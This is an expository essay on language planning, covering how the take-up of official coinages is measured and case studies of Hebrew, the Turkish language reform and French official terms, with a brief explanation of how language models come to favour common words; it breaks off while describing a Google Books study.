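# Can Language Planning Counter the Homogenizing Effect of AI-Generated Text?

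## What language planners do and how their effect on vocabulary is measured

Language planning is deliberate action by an authority, usually a government, to change how people use a language or what the language contains. States have used it to standardize spelling, to choose the language of schools and courts, and to replace foreign words with native ones. Academies and language offices in France, Quebec, Spain, Iceland, Israel and many other places still coin or select words, approve and publish them, and try to get people to adopt them.

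Linguists began to measure the results of language planning only in the 1970s, and the measurements remain patchy. Language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, now draft a good deal of what people send and publish, and most were trained mainly on English text. An official word therefore has to compete with alternatives in the text these models produce as well as in the words people choose themselves.

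The linguist Einar Haugen, who studied the remaking of Norwegian, popularized the term "language planning" around 1960. In 1969 Heinz Kloss divided it into corpus planning and status planning, a distinction scholars still use (Quirion 2000, *Aspects évaluatifs de l'implantation terminologique*). Corpus planning changes the language itself: its words, spelling and grammar. Status planning decides where people must or may use a language, for instance in schools, courts and workplaces. Coining a Hebrew word for "clutch" is corpus planning, while requiring garages to write their invoices in Hebrew would be status planning. Each tends to fail without the other. A court cannot switch to a language that lacks legal vocabulary, and a list of legal terms is of little use to lawyers who plead in another language.

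Cooper argues in *Language Planning and Social Change* that authorities always plan language for nonlinguistic ends, such as national integration, political control or economic development. A government may therefore be content with a campaign that left few new words in use, which is one reason to check official accounts of success against actual usage.

### From a committee to common use

The Academy of the Hebrew Language, which Israel founded in 1953, is responsible for words such as *rogla* ("spyware"), which was unusually slow to catch on. When a foreign word arrives, the Academy first decides whether to replace it. Its *When Should Foreign Words Be Replaced By Hebrew Words?* lists the considerations: how firmly the word has settled in everyday speech, how easily Hebrew speakers pronounce it, whether it yields verbs and adjectives, and whether a convenient and catchy Hebrew alternative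 exists. The Academy kept *psychologia* and *elektronika* in its dictionaries. For new Hebrew terms, it combines expert work with public inquiry, according to The American Israelite's *To refer to 'deep state,' Israel's official Hebrew language authority*.

Once approved, a proposed term becomes official. It is then published in dictionaries and often in a term bank, a searchable public database of official terms with their definitions and foreign equivalents. A committee has little power beyond this. *Rogla*, the Hebrew word for "spyware", was almost unused for twenty years, until a spyware scandal filled the Israeli news and it displaced the English word (The Times of Israel, *For Israel's language czar, reviving Hebrew means bringing it down*).

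Pierre Auger, who chaired the terminology commission of Quebec's language office, divided the planners' work into six stages in 1986: research, standardisation (the final choice of a term), dissemination, implantation, evaluation and updating. For measurement, implantation means the extent to which an official term has entered use. Evaluation came late to the field. In 1975 Quebec's language agency published a guide to making French a company's working language, but Quirion points out that its plan included no check on whether the terms had come into use.

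The omission is surprising, because failure is common. Mosaic's *How English Words Get Entrenched in Israeli Speech* (2016) discusses *biyush*, the official replacement for "shaming". Inventing such a word is easy, and fun for the experts on the committee, but winning public acceptance is far harder because people who already say "shaming" may keep saying it for a long time. Other words survive with a meaning nobody planned. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, the lexicographer who led the revival of spoken Hebrew, proposed *michlalah* for "university". An Academy official told JNS in *To refer to 'deep state,' Israel's official Hebrew language authority* that Israelis now use it for "college", while *meshoshah*, for "antenna", never caught on.

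### Asking people what they say

Researchers first measured implantation with surveys. Quirion considers Yafa Alloni-Fainberg's 1974 study of official Hebrew terms for car parts probably the earliest attempt. She asked 144 people whether they knew each of 25 official terms, how much they used it, and what they thought of official word-making in general.

Her design distinguished between knowing a term and using it. The distinction matters because a driver may recognise the Hebrew name of a part from a manual and still ask the mechanic for it in English. In a later study, Michel Chrétien questioned sales staff, technicians and customers of hi-fi shops in Montreal and found only a weak correspondence between the terms they knew and the terms they said they used, according to Quirion's *Facteurs sociaux de la variation terminologique dans les enquêtes d'implantation terminologique* (2013).

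Official terms can also be well established in use but poorly known among professionals. Daniel Gouadec's team in Rennes searched written and spoken material for 136 official French computing terms and found most of them well established. The team then asked 50 computing professionals to supply the terms for a set of definitions and to define official terms. The professionals did badly on the whole, as Francoeur (1998) reports in *Review of La mesure des mots*. This may be because technical writers and translators, who look terms up, had produced much of the material searched.

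Another weakness of surveys of use is that people misjudge their own speech. Anne Le Guilly-Wallis interviewed French computer specialists, one of whom said at the start that he used only English. His average use of the English terms in the official lists turned out to be 13 per cent, which he could not believe. Even that figure came from an interview, since nobody had recorded him at work.

### Counting competing words

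Researchers can get around self-report by counting words in texts. The raw count of an official term says little, because a term may be rare simply because few people discuss the thing it names. Quirion therefore uses an implantation coefficient, which compares the term with its competitors:

implantation coefficient = uses of the official term ÷ uses of all terms for the same concept

If a sample of newspapers and manuals contains 300 uses of an official term and 700 of its English rival, the official term's coefficient is 300 ÷ (300 + 700) = 0.3. The coefficient ranges from 0, when the official term never appears, to 1, when it is the only term used. The coefficients of all the competing terms, including the official one, add up to 1. The result depends a good deal on which competitors the researcher counts. If the researcher had missed 200 uses of a respelled version of the English word,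 the correct figure would be 300 ÷ 1,200 = 0.25.

Quirion gives more weight to a term's share of all mentions of a concept than to its number of uses. On his measure, a term used in six of six mentions scores 1, and a term used in 150 of 1,000 scores 0.15. The definition is reasonable, but six mentions are thin evidence, because a term with a true share of 0.7 would score 1 by chance in about 12 per cent of samples that size. If the sample never mentions the concept, the coefficient is undefined, and the researcher has to work out whether the texts were the wrong ones or the commission had named something that nobody talks about.

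Someone also has to check what the word means in the search results. A count of *michlalah* in the Israeli press would make Ben-Yehuda's term for "university" look very successful, although hardly any of those uses would have that meaning.

The choice of texts also complicates measurement. In the 1990s the French government's language office commissioned five university teams to study the effect of official terms and let each choose its method. Francoeur reports that one team combined 249 medical titles with interviews, another relied on the terms 20 remote-sensing specialists said they used, and a third declined to produce figures. She thinks this variety enriches the collection, but it also makes the results very hard to compare. Quirion also objects that researchers had generally picked the texts they thought important, which he likens to estimating the share of Spanish speakers in the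 United States from the states along the Mexican border.

His own protocol uses random sampling instead:

- The researcher chooses a field and lists its official terms with all their competitors.
- The researcher lists the institutions that produce texts in that field, in four groups: public administration, business, education and the media.
- A random draw selects institutions from each group, or takes all of them where a group is small. A further draw selects among their publications.
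- From each long publication the researcher takes pages at regular intervals, for example one in ten.
- Software indexes the pages, the researcher checks the meaning of each occurrence in context, and the coefficients follow.

The average of the coefficients gives a figure for the whole field. This figure is crude because a concept that appears six times counts as much as one that appears a thousand times. But a second researcher who repeats the procedure should get roughly the same answer, which Quirion could not say of any earlier study.

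The protocol deliberately excludes private speech and letters because language laws mostly bind institutions. This seriously limits what it can show about the vocabulary people use. Several Quebec planners assumed that institutional wording spreads into everyday speech, but Christiane Loubier and Yves Gambier replied that no research had confirmed this. An example from hockey gives some reason to doubt it. The word *referee* had disappeared from French-language writing in Quebec by 1920, yet in the late 1970s the researcher Stanley Aléong heard a French-speaking coach shout it at a French-speaking referee. Quirion's 2013 review quotes the episode.

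### Before, after, and the question of cause

To detect change, researchers repeat the count on texts from before and after an official decision, and their conclusion can depend on the dates they choose. In the 1970s, France made *clairance* the official term for a medical measure of how fast the body clears a substance from the blood. According to Francoeur, Philippe Thoiron's team in Lyon found that writers hardly used it before 1984 and preferred the English "clearance", but that *clairance* was the more common term from 1985. Researchers would have judged the official term a failure if they had stopped counting in 1983, but a success if they had continued to 1990.

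Neither study could have shown that the decree caused the change. Textbooks, journal editors and a new generation of doctors could all have contributed in the years between the decision and the reversal. The Lyon team also noticed that official terms close to the English form in sound or spelling, such as *clairance*, generally did well.

The way planners pick words makes the problem worse. Quebec's language office can make a term official on the ground that it is a new word whose use is still limited, so some official terms may already be spreading when the office decides. A French team that studied genetic engineering went further and advised commissions to collect the forms that specialists produce spontaneously, because those have the best chance of catching on. A commission that follows this sensible advice will see the use of its terms rise even if its decisions have no effect.

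A change of topic can also increase a word's use. *Rogla* became common because of a news story, but if the Academy had approved it that same year, a before-and-after chart would have made the approval look like the cause. The Academy does deserve some credit, since it had made a Hebrew word available to journalists when they needed one. For many words, it is probably more accurate to say this than to say that official approval changes usage. The raw count may also rise because people use the official word more often in another sense, so the check of each occurrence in context has to cover both periods.

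A word's usage can change for many possible reasons. *Terminological Variation in Francophone Countries*, a study of computing vocabulary in France, Quebec, Belgium and Switzerland, sorts them into properties of the term itself, social factors, psychological factors and factors outside terminology. Comparing countries can partly separate the effect of an official ruling from these other causes. If a word's usage trend changes soon after a ruling in one country, but not in another country with the same language and no such ruling, there is much stronger evidence that the ruling had an effect. Comparing the word with similar words that received no official backing serves the same purpose.

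### How a language model comes to prefer a word

A language model learns about competing words from text people have already written. Software first splits a huge body of text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. During training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Large models repeat this process over trillions of tokens.

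The model's probabilities come to resemble its training text. Suppose the invented term with a coefficient of 0.3 and its English equivalent are each a single token. In the sort of sentence where writers used the invented term 30 per cent of the time, the model will tend to give it a probability near 0.3 and the English word one near 0.7. The model's output can favour the more common word more strongly than the training text did. A program that always takes the most probable token would write the English word every time, so the invented term's share would fall from 0.3 to 0. Many systems choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, but first increase the advantage of the more probable ones. One such setting squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which lowers 0.3 to about 0.16.

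By default, a language model tends to use the terms that are most frequent in its training text. A formal document, or an instruction to use official terms, changes how likely it is to choose each term. Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training on chosen examples or human ratings, does the same. A newly approved term still starts at a disadvantage, because most or all of the training text dates from before its approval.

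The difficulty is greater in a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train a model on. Even a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource if they write mostly in another language. The training text may contain an ordinary word only a few times and a recent official term not at all. Because a model usually uses the same parameters for all its languages, patterns from English can shape its output where text in the language is scarce.

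## Turkey: a state replaces Arabic and Persian words

In the 1930s the Turkish government set out to remove thousands of Arabic and Persian words from the written language. In *The Turkish Language Reform*, the linguist Geoffrey Lewis (1999) considers this campaign longer and more effective than similar ones in other countries. A later researcher counted words in newspapers from before, during and after the campaign, and these counts can be used to check Lewis's judgement.

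The educated classes of the Ottoman Empire wrote a Turkish so full of Arabic and Persian vocabulary and grammar that most people could not follow it. Many of the borrowings replaced words Turkish already had. By the fourteenth century, for example, the Persian *şehir* had replaced the Turkish *balık* ("city"). Turkish also borrowed groups of related Arabic words, because a single Arabic root can yield a dozen: along with *ilim* ("knowledge") came the words for "scholar", "known" and "teacher". Journalists had argued for simpler prose since the 1860s (Cristaldi, 2023, *A Linguistic Analysis of Turkish Newspapers*), but the state rarely took up the question before the Republic.

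### Script, press and schools

The government changed the alphabet first. On 1 November 1928 the Grand National Assembly voted to replace the Arabic script with a Latin one, and the law took effect two days later. It banned teaching from books in the old script and, after the end of the year, publishing new books in it. Advisers had proposed a transition of five or fifteen years, but President Mustafa Kemal, later known as Atatürk, refused because people would go on reading whatever remained in the old script.

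The new Latin alphabet also removed one reason for using Arabic words by making Turkish words just as clear in writing. The Arabic script shows few vowels, while Turkish has eight, so the same letters could mean either that Mehmed had become a pasha or that Mehmed Pasha had died. Sir Charles Eliot noted in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1926 that writers often chose Arabic synonyms because readers could be sure how to read them.

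Atatürk founded the Turkish Language Association in July 1932, and its first big task was collecting words. Army officers, teachers, tax officials and government doctors wrote down the words they heard people use, under committees chaired by provincial governors. Within a year they had returned 125,988 slips, from which the Association kept 35,357 words. Scholars combed dictionaries and more than 150 old texts for more. From March to July 1933 the newspaper *Hakimiyet-i Milliye* printed daily lists of Arabic and Persian words and asked readers for Turkish replacements. The lists covered 1,382 words, and the organizers accepted 640 of the suggestions.

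In 1934 the Association published the words it had collected, almost unsorted. A reader who looked up "gift" found 77 alternatives. That year the linguist Agop Dilâçar visited the newspaper *Akşam* and saw the editor send a leading article he had written in Ottoman to a "substitutor". The substitutor looked up the Ottoman words and replaced them with whichever Turkish equivalents he liked, so a substitutor at another paper might have chosen different ones.

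Schools probably had a more lasting effect. The Education Ministry approved new terms for textbooks and sent word lists to teachers. In the winter of 1936–37 Atatürk wrote a short geometry book, which the ministry published anonymously as a guide for teachers and textbook authors. Its word for "triangle", *üçgen*, replaced the Arabic *müselles*, and many of its other terms are still in regular use. Pupils who learned the word *üçgen* when they first learned about triangles had no older term to unlearn.

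By the mid-1930s Atatürk had stopped trying to purge everyday vocabulary. In 1935 and 1936 he promoted the Sun-Language Theory, which traced all human speech to Turkish. The theory was baseless, but it justified keeping Arabic words, since they supposedly came from Turkish. Turkish writers still dispute whether he launched it for that purpose.

### Counting the words in five newspapers

In 1973 the linguist Kâmile Imer published *Türk Yazı Dilinde Dil Devriminin Başlangıcından 1965 Yılı Sonuna Kadar Özleşme Üzerine*, which counted words by origin in five newspapers: *Cumhuriyet*, *Ulus*, *Akşam*, *Milliyet* and *Hürriyet*. She picked 200-word news texts at random and sorted the words using the Association's dictionary, leaving out proper names, abbreviations and numbers. She put Ottoman compounds and words that combined an Arabic or Persian base with a Turkish ending in a separate group.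 She concentrated on news because it is close to both speech and writing and, unlike a novel, does not depend on one author's opinions about language.

| Year | Turkish | Arabic | Other foreign | Persian, mixed and Ottoman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 35% | 51% | 6% | 8% |
| 1936 | 48% | 39% | 5% | 8% |
| 1946 | 57% | 28% | 7% | 8% |
| 1951 | 51% | 35% | 6% | 8% |
| 1956 | 51% | 35.5% | 7.5% | 6% |
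| 1961 | 56% | 30.5% | 6% | 7.5% |
| 1965 | 60.5% | 26% | 8.5% | 5% |

The Arabic share halved in 34 years. Words from other foreign languages, mostly Western ones, became somewhat more common over the same period.

Imer warns that her figures are only indicative, and the averages do not always cover the same newspapers. The 1931 figure comes from *Cumhuriyet* and *Ulus* alone, while the 1965 figure covers all five papers. The Turkish share in *Cumhuriyet* and *Ulus* reached about 55 per cent in 1965, so comparing only those two gives a rise of 20 points instead of 25, which is still very large.

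Imer's choice of dictionary looks more worrying. In 1936 the Association's journal announced that 583 words listed in dictionaries as Arabic, Persian or otherwise foreign had Turkish roots. Such labels would inflate the Turkish share in 1931 as well as in 1965, so they cannot easily explain the rise. Cristaldi's separate count, which used three etymological dictionaries, gives similar levels. In 60 newspaper articles from 1932 to 1936, Cristaldi found 49 per cent Turkish words, close to Imer's 48 per cent for 1936. In 60 articles from 1862 to 1923, she found 35 per cent, the same as Imer's figure for 1931.

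### How much of the change the state caused

The best evidence that the state made a difference is what happened after the government withdrew its support in the 1950s. The government restored the Ottoman names of several public bodies, including the court of accounts, which changed from *Sayıştay* back to *Divanı Muhasebat*. The share of Turkish words in newspapers fell from 57 to 51 per cent. After the military coup of 1960, the Association appealed to the prime minister's office, and every ministry received a circular with instructions to avoid foreign words that had Turkish equivalents. The share rose to 60.5 per cent by 1965. Slow trends such as growing literacy or the arrival of younger journalists would not produce a fall followed by a recovery.

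The yearly figures fit this account less well. Most of the fall between 1946 and 1951 came from *Ulus*, where the Turkish share dropped from 61 to 48.6 per cent, while in *Cumhuriyet* it rose slightly. *Cumhuriyet*'s share fell to a low of 44.5 per cent in 1957 but was back at 53.5 per cent in 1958, two years before the coup. In the literary magazine *Varlık*, the share rose from 62.6 per cent in 1951 to 76 per cent in 1960, despite a dip in 1957. Imer notes that most magazine writers favoured the reform or at least took a moderate line. They seem to have continued the reform without the government, while newspapers followed the government more closely.

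The samples are also small. If half the words in a 200-word text are Turkish, the margin of error is about seven points either way, even if every word is an independent draw. Words in a news report are far from independent, because word choice depends heavily on the subject. Cristaldi prints two reports from 1933, one about a man who fell from a tram and one about new fees for porters. The first is largely Turkish, while the second contains a great many Arabic words. Imer found magazine articles from a single year with Turkish shares of 55 and 88 per cent, and she does not state how many texts she used for each newspaper figure. The choice of articles could account for much of a six-point fall.

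The Turkish share in *Cumhuriyet* rose from 37.6 per cent in 1934 to 63 per cent in 1935, then fell to 45 per cent in 1936. One or two unusual articles might explain the peak, but Imer thinks the cause was political, because the search for replacements slowed after 1935. Figures from the magazine *Yücel* support her explanation, since the Turkish share there fell from 67 per cent in 1935 to 52.6 per cent in 1937. If she is right, official pressure could change a newspaper's vocabulary within a year, but much of the change disappeared when the pressure eased. The 1935 count may have measured substitutors' work more than journalists' own vocabulary, which would make it poor evidence of implantation.

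Some of the change also came too early for the Association to have caused it. The share of Arabic words in *Cumhuriyet* fell from 53.6 per cent in 1930 to 47.6 per cent in 1931, as Imer herself points out. The new alphabet and the older campaign for simpler prose may have contributed. But this early decline is uncertain, because the Arabic share in *Ulus* rose from 54.8 per cent in 1931 to 59.3 per cent in 1932.

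A rise of 20 points or more over three decades is too large to be a sampling accident, and the state very probably caused much of it. The counts cannot show how much the Association's own terms contributed, because a journalist who replaced an Arabic word with an ordinary Turkish one raised the Turkish share as much as one who used a term from the Association. The counts also do not show that individual writers changed their habits. Falih Rıfkı Atay, who had served on the commission that designed the alphabet, used 66 per cent Turkish words in a book of 1933 and 65 per cent in one of 1949.

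### The later attempt on Western words

The Association had much less success replacing words from French, Italian and other Western languages. *Tanzimat Dönemi’nde Türkçeye Giren Batı Dilleri Kaynaklı Kelimelere Önerilen Karşılıklar Hakkında Değerlendirme* (Kurtulmuş, 2025) examines 88 Western words that entered Turkish during the Ottoman reforms of 1839 to 1876, along with the 176 equivalents that the Association proposed for them in guides published between 1972 and 2008. Kurtulmuş looked up both sets in four collections of modern Turkish, the largest of which contains about 700 million words.

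For each pair he divided the frequency of the equivalent by that of the loanword. *Program* occurred 121,407 times and its proposed replacement *izlence* 90 times, a ratio of about 0.0007, or seven uses of *izlence* for every 10,000 of *program*. The 176 equivalents divided as follows:

- 43 (24 per cent) had never caught on, with no uses or almost none.
- 60 (34 per cent) were almost absent, at less than a twentieth of the loanword's frequency.
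- 29 (16.5 per cent) were in limited use, above that level but still less common than the loanword.
- 44 (25 per cent) were relatively successful, at least as common as the loanword.

Some of the successes are real, such as *demiryolu* ("railway"), which occurred 14,242 times, compared with 103 for the French-derived *şimendifer*. Others appear only because Kurtulmuş, as he acknowledges, counted words without checking their meaning. One proposed replacement for *entrika* ("intrigue") was *oyun*, the everyday word for "game", and nearly all of its 223,287 uses must have had nothing to do with intrigue. The true success rate is therefore below 25 per cent. Another of the successes, *milyar* ("billion"), is itself a foreign word.

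This result is not directly comparable with Imer's, because she measured the origin of all the words in a text, while Kurtulmuş tested proposals one by one. The Association often proposed several equivalents for the same loanword, and at most one or two of them could succeed. Of the 88 loanwords, 32 had at least one equivalent that matched or overtook them, though the flaw in the counting inflates that number too. The proposals of the 1930s would have done badly in the same test, since at most one of the 77 words for "gift" could become the usual one. The 1934 compilation offered 22 words for "story", but did not include *öykü*, the word that eventually prevailed.

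Even so, the Western words clearly survived better. Kurtulmuş attributes this mainly to timing, since newspapers had spread them in the nineteenth century, about a hundred years before the guides appeared. He advises planners to supply a Turkish term before the foreign one becomes common. His advice is sensible, but timing cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the Arabic words had been in Turkish for much longer. It probably mattered more that the Arabic words belonged to writing. Imer holds that Arabic and Persian had little effect on popular speech, so a journalist who dropped an Arabic word could often use one that readers already said at home, whereas *program* and *fabrika* ("factory") were themselves everyday words.

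The state also later had less power to impose new words, or used less of it. Atatürk's government changed the alphabet within a few months in 1928 and put new terms into schoolbooks in the 1930s. By the 1970s a newspaper's choice of words had become a political statement, as Rona notes in *Pure speech and its day of political power*. After the 1980 coup, the authorities absorbed the Turkish Language Association into a new organization, and official promotion of "pure Turkish" ended.

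Prestige was also a factor. The Republic wanted to leave the Ottoman past behind and join the West, so Arabic words had less prestige than Western ones. Atatürk's most extreme speech in the new vocabulary, given at a banquet for the Swedish crown prince in 1934, contained only two words of Arabic origin but kept three French ones. *An Evaluation of the Turkish Language Reform After 60 Years* (1995) found that the reform was losing force and that Western words, especially English ones, were taking the place once held by Arabic and Persian. Because timing, state power and prestige all changed between the two campaigns, the Turkish evidence cannot show which mattered most.

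### The cost to later readers

Lewis calls the reform a "catastrophic success". His main example is the speech Atatürk gave over six days in 1927 about the founding of the Republic. Younger Turks found it increasingly hard to understand, and in 1963 a version appeared in "present-day language". An edition in Latin letters had existed since 1934, so the alphabet was not the obstacle. *Modern Turkish*, in the Dublin Review of Books, quotes a 2002 lecture in which Lewis said that spoken Turkish had changed less, but that everything written before the early 1930s was becoming more obscure to each new generation.

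He regrets the loss of the livelier Turkish that novelists were writing in the 1920s and 1930s, and of precise words that nobody replaced. He does not mourn Ottoman itself, which he thinks was outdated. In 1984 he heard an anthropologist in Ankara try three words for "universal". The speaker used the Ottoman word, saw that it was poorly received, tried a new Turkish one, and then resorted to the French.

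Supporters of the reform think this criticism is exaggerated. Imer cites an estimate by Ömer Asım Aksoy that no more than 1,200 words separate the generations, about 4.5 per cent of a vocabulary of 27,000. But that is a share of dictionary entries, and a few hundred unfamiliar common words can make a page unreadable. Rona has a better objection, which is that younger people grew up with the new language, so for them the reform was a success without the catastrophe. Lewis himself exempts technical terms from his criticism. Before 1937, children learned the formula for the area of a triangle in a sentence made up almost entirely of Arabic words. Lewis counts the Turkish terms that replaced them among Atatürk's greatest gifts to his people.

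## France: official substitutes for English words

The French government has published official substitutes for English words since the early 1970s. Only the state's own services have to use them, so France relies mostly on people choosing to adopt them. Atatürk's government, by contrast, could put new words into schoolbooks and newspapers within a few years. Zsombok, who studied the French press, concluded that official approval can help a word spread, but Berthele, who searched six decades of French books, detected no lasting effect.

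### How a word becomes official

The work starts in the ministries, where 19 groups of experts look for new concepts that have no French name or that people know by an English one. Nearly 400 volunteers sit on these groups, according to the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française's *Rapport annuel d'activité en 2024* (2025). The public can also suggest concepts through FranceTerme, the official term bank, and did so 270 times in 2024. University teams supply evidence of how specialists use the competing words. Each group then writes definitions, chooses terms and sends a list to the Commission, a 19-member body attached to the prime minister's office.

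The Commission wants terms that are needed, apt, clear, consistent with earlier official terms and well formed as French. It sends those it adopts to the Académie française, the body of writers and scholars that has compiled a dictionary of French since the seventeenth century. The Académie has four months to reply and took a little over eight weeks on average in 2024. The experts answer its comments, the Commission examines the list again, and the result goes back to the Académie, which must agree to a term before it can go forward. The minister responsible for the field then has a month to object. If the minister does not object, the term appears in the *Journal officiel*, the government gazette, and in FranceTerme. In 2024 the Commission published 228 terms, including *instruction* for the "prompt" given to an AI system.

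The Académie can veto terms but does not usually invent them. It opposed *fanafiction*, a Quebec term for "fan fiction", and France recommends *fiction de fan* instead. The experts proposed *sexualité chimique* for "chemsex". The Académie thought this too broad and suggested *sexualité sous drogue*, which the experts accepted but changed to *sexualité sous drogues*.

The Académie does not always use the terms it approves. In 2024, with the Académie's agreement, the Commission recommended *culture de la déconstruction* for "woke culture" and rejected *wokisme*. Later that year the Académie completed its dictionary, whose definitions of *woke* and *wokisme* do not mention the official term.

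In 2024, the Commission took an average of 7.5 months to publish a list after receiving it, but much of the delay comes earlier. The experts began studying *financement participatif* ("crowdfunding") in 2010, and it became official in May 2013. Other official equivalents took far longer. Julia (2022), in *Anglicismes et « unilinguisme »*, looked up when English words first appeared in three national newspapers. "Bashing" was in *Le Figaro* by 1997, sixteen years before *éreintage* became its official equivalent. "Burn-out" was in *Libération* by January 1995, more than seventeen years before *syndrome d'épuisement professionnel* became official.

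A quick decision does not guarantee success either. *Baladodiffusion* became official in December 2006, less than two and a half years after *Libération* first printed "podcast". The three newspapers have used *baladodiffusion* 24 times and "podcast" 1,053 times. In 2020 the Commission tried again with *audio à la demande*.

### What the Toubon Law requires

In 1975 the French Parliament prohibited the use of any foreign term for which an approved French one existed, according to a timeline from the Ministère de la Culture. The Toubon Law of August 1994, named after the culture minister Jacques Toubon, has a reputation for banning English words, but the 1975 law came closer to doing so.

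The 1994 law is mainly status planning. It requires French in certain situations, such as advertising, but also allows foreign expressions. An advertiser can keep an English slogan if a French translation beside it is equally easy to read, hear or understand. Julia describes one aim as helping French speakers who do not know English, and the Ministère de la Culture's *Rapport au Parlement sur la langue française* (2025) presents the law as establishing a "right to French". Any clear French wording serves this purpose, so a company that translates its slogan does not have to look anything up in FranceTerme.

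A decree of July 1996 requires state administrations and services to use official terms. Parliament had voted for a wider obligation in 1994, but the Constitutional Council struck down the part that applied to private individuals and companies because it violated freedom of expression. A civil servant must therefore write *courriel* for "email", while a journalist or a software company can write "mail". France took *courriel* from Quebec and made it official in 2003, and the Commission's annual report uses it throughout. Quebec regulates language in private workplaces more than France does, and official terms have been more successful there.

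### Writers who must comply and writers who need not

Only the state is obliged to use the official terms, so researchers can compare writers who have to use them with writers who do not. Rebeyrolle, Tanguy and Josselin-Leray (2018), in *Laboratoire d'observation de l'usage terminologique*, describe two such comparisons, from 2001 and 2007, which counted terms in economics and finance. For 2001, the researchers downloaded 23 million words from selected websites and searched for 307 official terms, 313 English equivalents and 17 other forms that the Commission had rejected. They left out very ambiguous words, such as *accord*.

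| Websites, 2001 | Official terms per 100,000 words | English terms per 100,000 words | Official share of all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 152 | 5 | 96% |
| *Ouest-France* (regional daily) | 160 | 28 | 85% |
| *L'Expansion* (business magazine) | 162 | 38 | 76% |
| Chambers of commerce | 234 | 88 | 73% |
| *Les Échos* (financial daily) | 272 | 191 | 59% |
| Business schools | 242 | 363 | 40% |

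These figures do not fully support Rebeyrolle and colleagues' conclusion that only people who have to follow the recommendations do so. *Ouest-France* had no obligation and still used official terms 85 per cent of the time, whereas the business schools preferred English. The private sites differ more from one another than *Ouest-France* does from the state, so readership probably matters as well as the law.

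The shares also overstate how far the official terms have replaced English ones. They add up all the words in each group, whereas the implantation coefficient compares words for the same concept. A common French term therefore raises the official share even if nobody in France uses its English equivalent. Only 86 of the 313 English terms occurred in the 2001 texts, compared with 161 of the official ones.

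In 2007 the public sites still used official terms almost exclusively. Only two private sources remained in the collection, *L'Expansion* and the chambers of commerce, so the second count gives little evidence of change outside the state. It does show that many terms had not caught on, since 195 of the 307 did not occur once in 30 million words.

The researchers looked at two concepts more closely. *Zone euro* became official in September 1999, the year the currency was launched, and appeared much more often than "euro area" and *euroland* in both counts. *Veille économique*, official since 1998, was supposed to replace "business intelligence". By 2007 people were writing about the concept much more but calling it *intelligence économique*, a closer copy of the English that the Commission had rejected. Even the finance ministry's site often used the rejected form. Only the Court of Auditors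 kept to the official term, though all this rests on a few dozen occurrences.

More recent evidence also suggests that state bodies do not always comply. In 2023 and 2024, about ten years after *mégadonnées* ("big data") was approved, the culture ministry's language office checked its use. It found that institutional websites still mostly used "big data", and that they used *données massives*, another French equivalent, more often than the official term. The Commission's report on 2023, published by Vie publique, includes these results.

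### Official terms in the press

Newspapers are a harder test because editors don't have to obey the decree. In *Prescribing French*, Zsombok (2020) compared how the press used official terms before and after their official publication.

*Le Monde* and the Catholic daily *La Croix* were much more likely to use the official term than *Journal du Net*, an online publication about digital business. This resembles the gap between *Ouest-France* and the business schools. Writers for a general audience have reason to choose a French word that every reader will understand, while people in the technology industry already use the English one at work.

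Use varied as much between terms as between publications. *Tablette* ("tablet computer") and *liseuse* ("e-reader") rose strongly, but *ordiphone* ("smartphone", a blend of the French words for "computer" and "telephone") and *mot-dièse* ("hashtag") did not. The two that succeeded were ordinary French words that acquired a new meaning, and *tablette* is also close to the English form, which the Lyon team had found to be an advantage for medical terms. The other two were new compounds that had to displace English words already in everyday use. The Commission has since given up on *ordiphone*. It now recommends *mobile multifonction*, or simply *mobile*, according to The Connexion's *It's not a smartphone, it's a 'mobile multifonction'*.

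The language office is much more positive about *mot-dièse*, which became official in January 2013. According to its figures, also in the report published by Vie publique, the number of French web pages with the word grew exponentially. But the office counted pages that contain both *mot-dièse* and "hashtag", and many of these may only explain that *mot-dièse* is the official word for "hashtag". The count could also have grown just because people wrote more about hashtags.

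Zsombok concludes that approval helps when a word has already begun to spread. This is plausible, because a journalist who has seen *liseuse* a few times may adopt it once it appears in both the *Journal officiel* and a newspaper's style guide. Approval may also settle which of several French candidates people use. But a word that has begun to spread would probably have kept spreading anyway, so comparing the years before and after approval can't easily show whether approval helped.

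Suppose a French word starts out rare, its odds against the English word double every year, and official approval has no effect on this growth. Three years before approval, people use the French word once for every 32 uses of the English one, a share of 3 per cent. In the year of approval the ratio is 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, and three years later it is 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The French word's share rises 17 percentage points in the three years before approval and 47 in the three years after. Successful new words often spread this way, slowly at first and then fast, so a steeper rise after approval is weak evidence that approval had an effect.

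An analyst could also make the opposite mistake of concluding that approval helped only the words that were already spreading, when it had helped all of them equally. If approval doubled the odds of every word being used, a word with a share of 1 per cent would rise to only 2 per cent, while one with a share of 33 per cent would rise to 50 per cent.

As in Quebec, the experts may also pick words that are already spreading. They study usage before they choose, and for *financement participatif* they had many competing terms to consider, including *financement collaboratif* and *financement par la foule*. The failures Zsombok reports are easier to interpret. *Ordiphone* and *mot-dièse* had official status but were little used, so approval alone is clearly not enough to make a word spread.

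Julia's counts show that even *Le Monde* rarely uses some official terms. He compared ten English words with their official equivalents in *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *Libération* from 1995 onwards. In *Le Monde*, *infox* appeared 91 times and "fake news" 627 times, which gives an implantation coefficient of 0.13. The coefficient of *heure de grande écoute* ("prime time") was 0.15, and that of *syndrome d'épuisement professionnel* only 0.02.

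These shares are very low, but Julia chose his words from the anglicisms that official bodies and purists attack most often, and they attack them because they are so common. Many of his counts also cover years before the French term became official. He reports that seven of the ten English words were 10 to 288 times as frequent as their equivalents, but his own table gives a ratio of about 9 for "prime time" and 1.3 for "low cost", which competed with the widely used *à bas prix*. For the other three words, "coach", "live" and "vintage", the French equivalents were more frequent. Julia does not credit the Commission with this, because *entraîneur* ("coach") and *en direct* ("live") were in common use long before the English words arrived.

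### Six decades of books

Berthele (2015), in *Googling Toubon*, searched a much larger collection of text over a longer period. He took the official terms for sport and telecommunications from two government brochures and looked for them in the French part of Google Books for every year from 1950 to 2008. He counted a noun only when it followed a French article such as *le* or *une*, because the collection also contains English passages.

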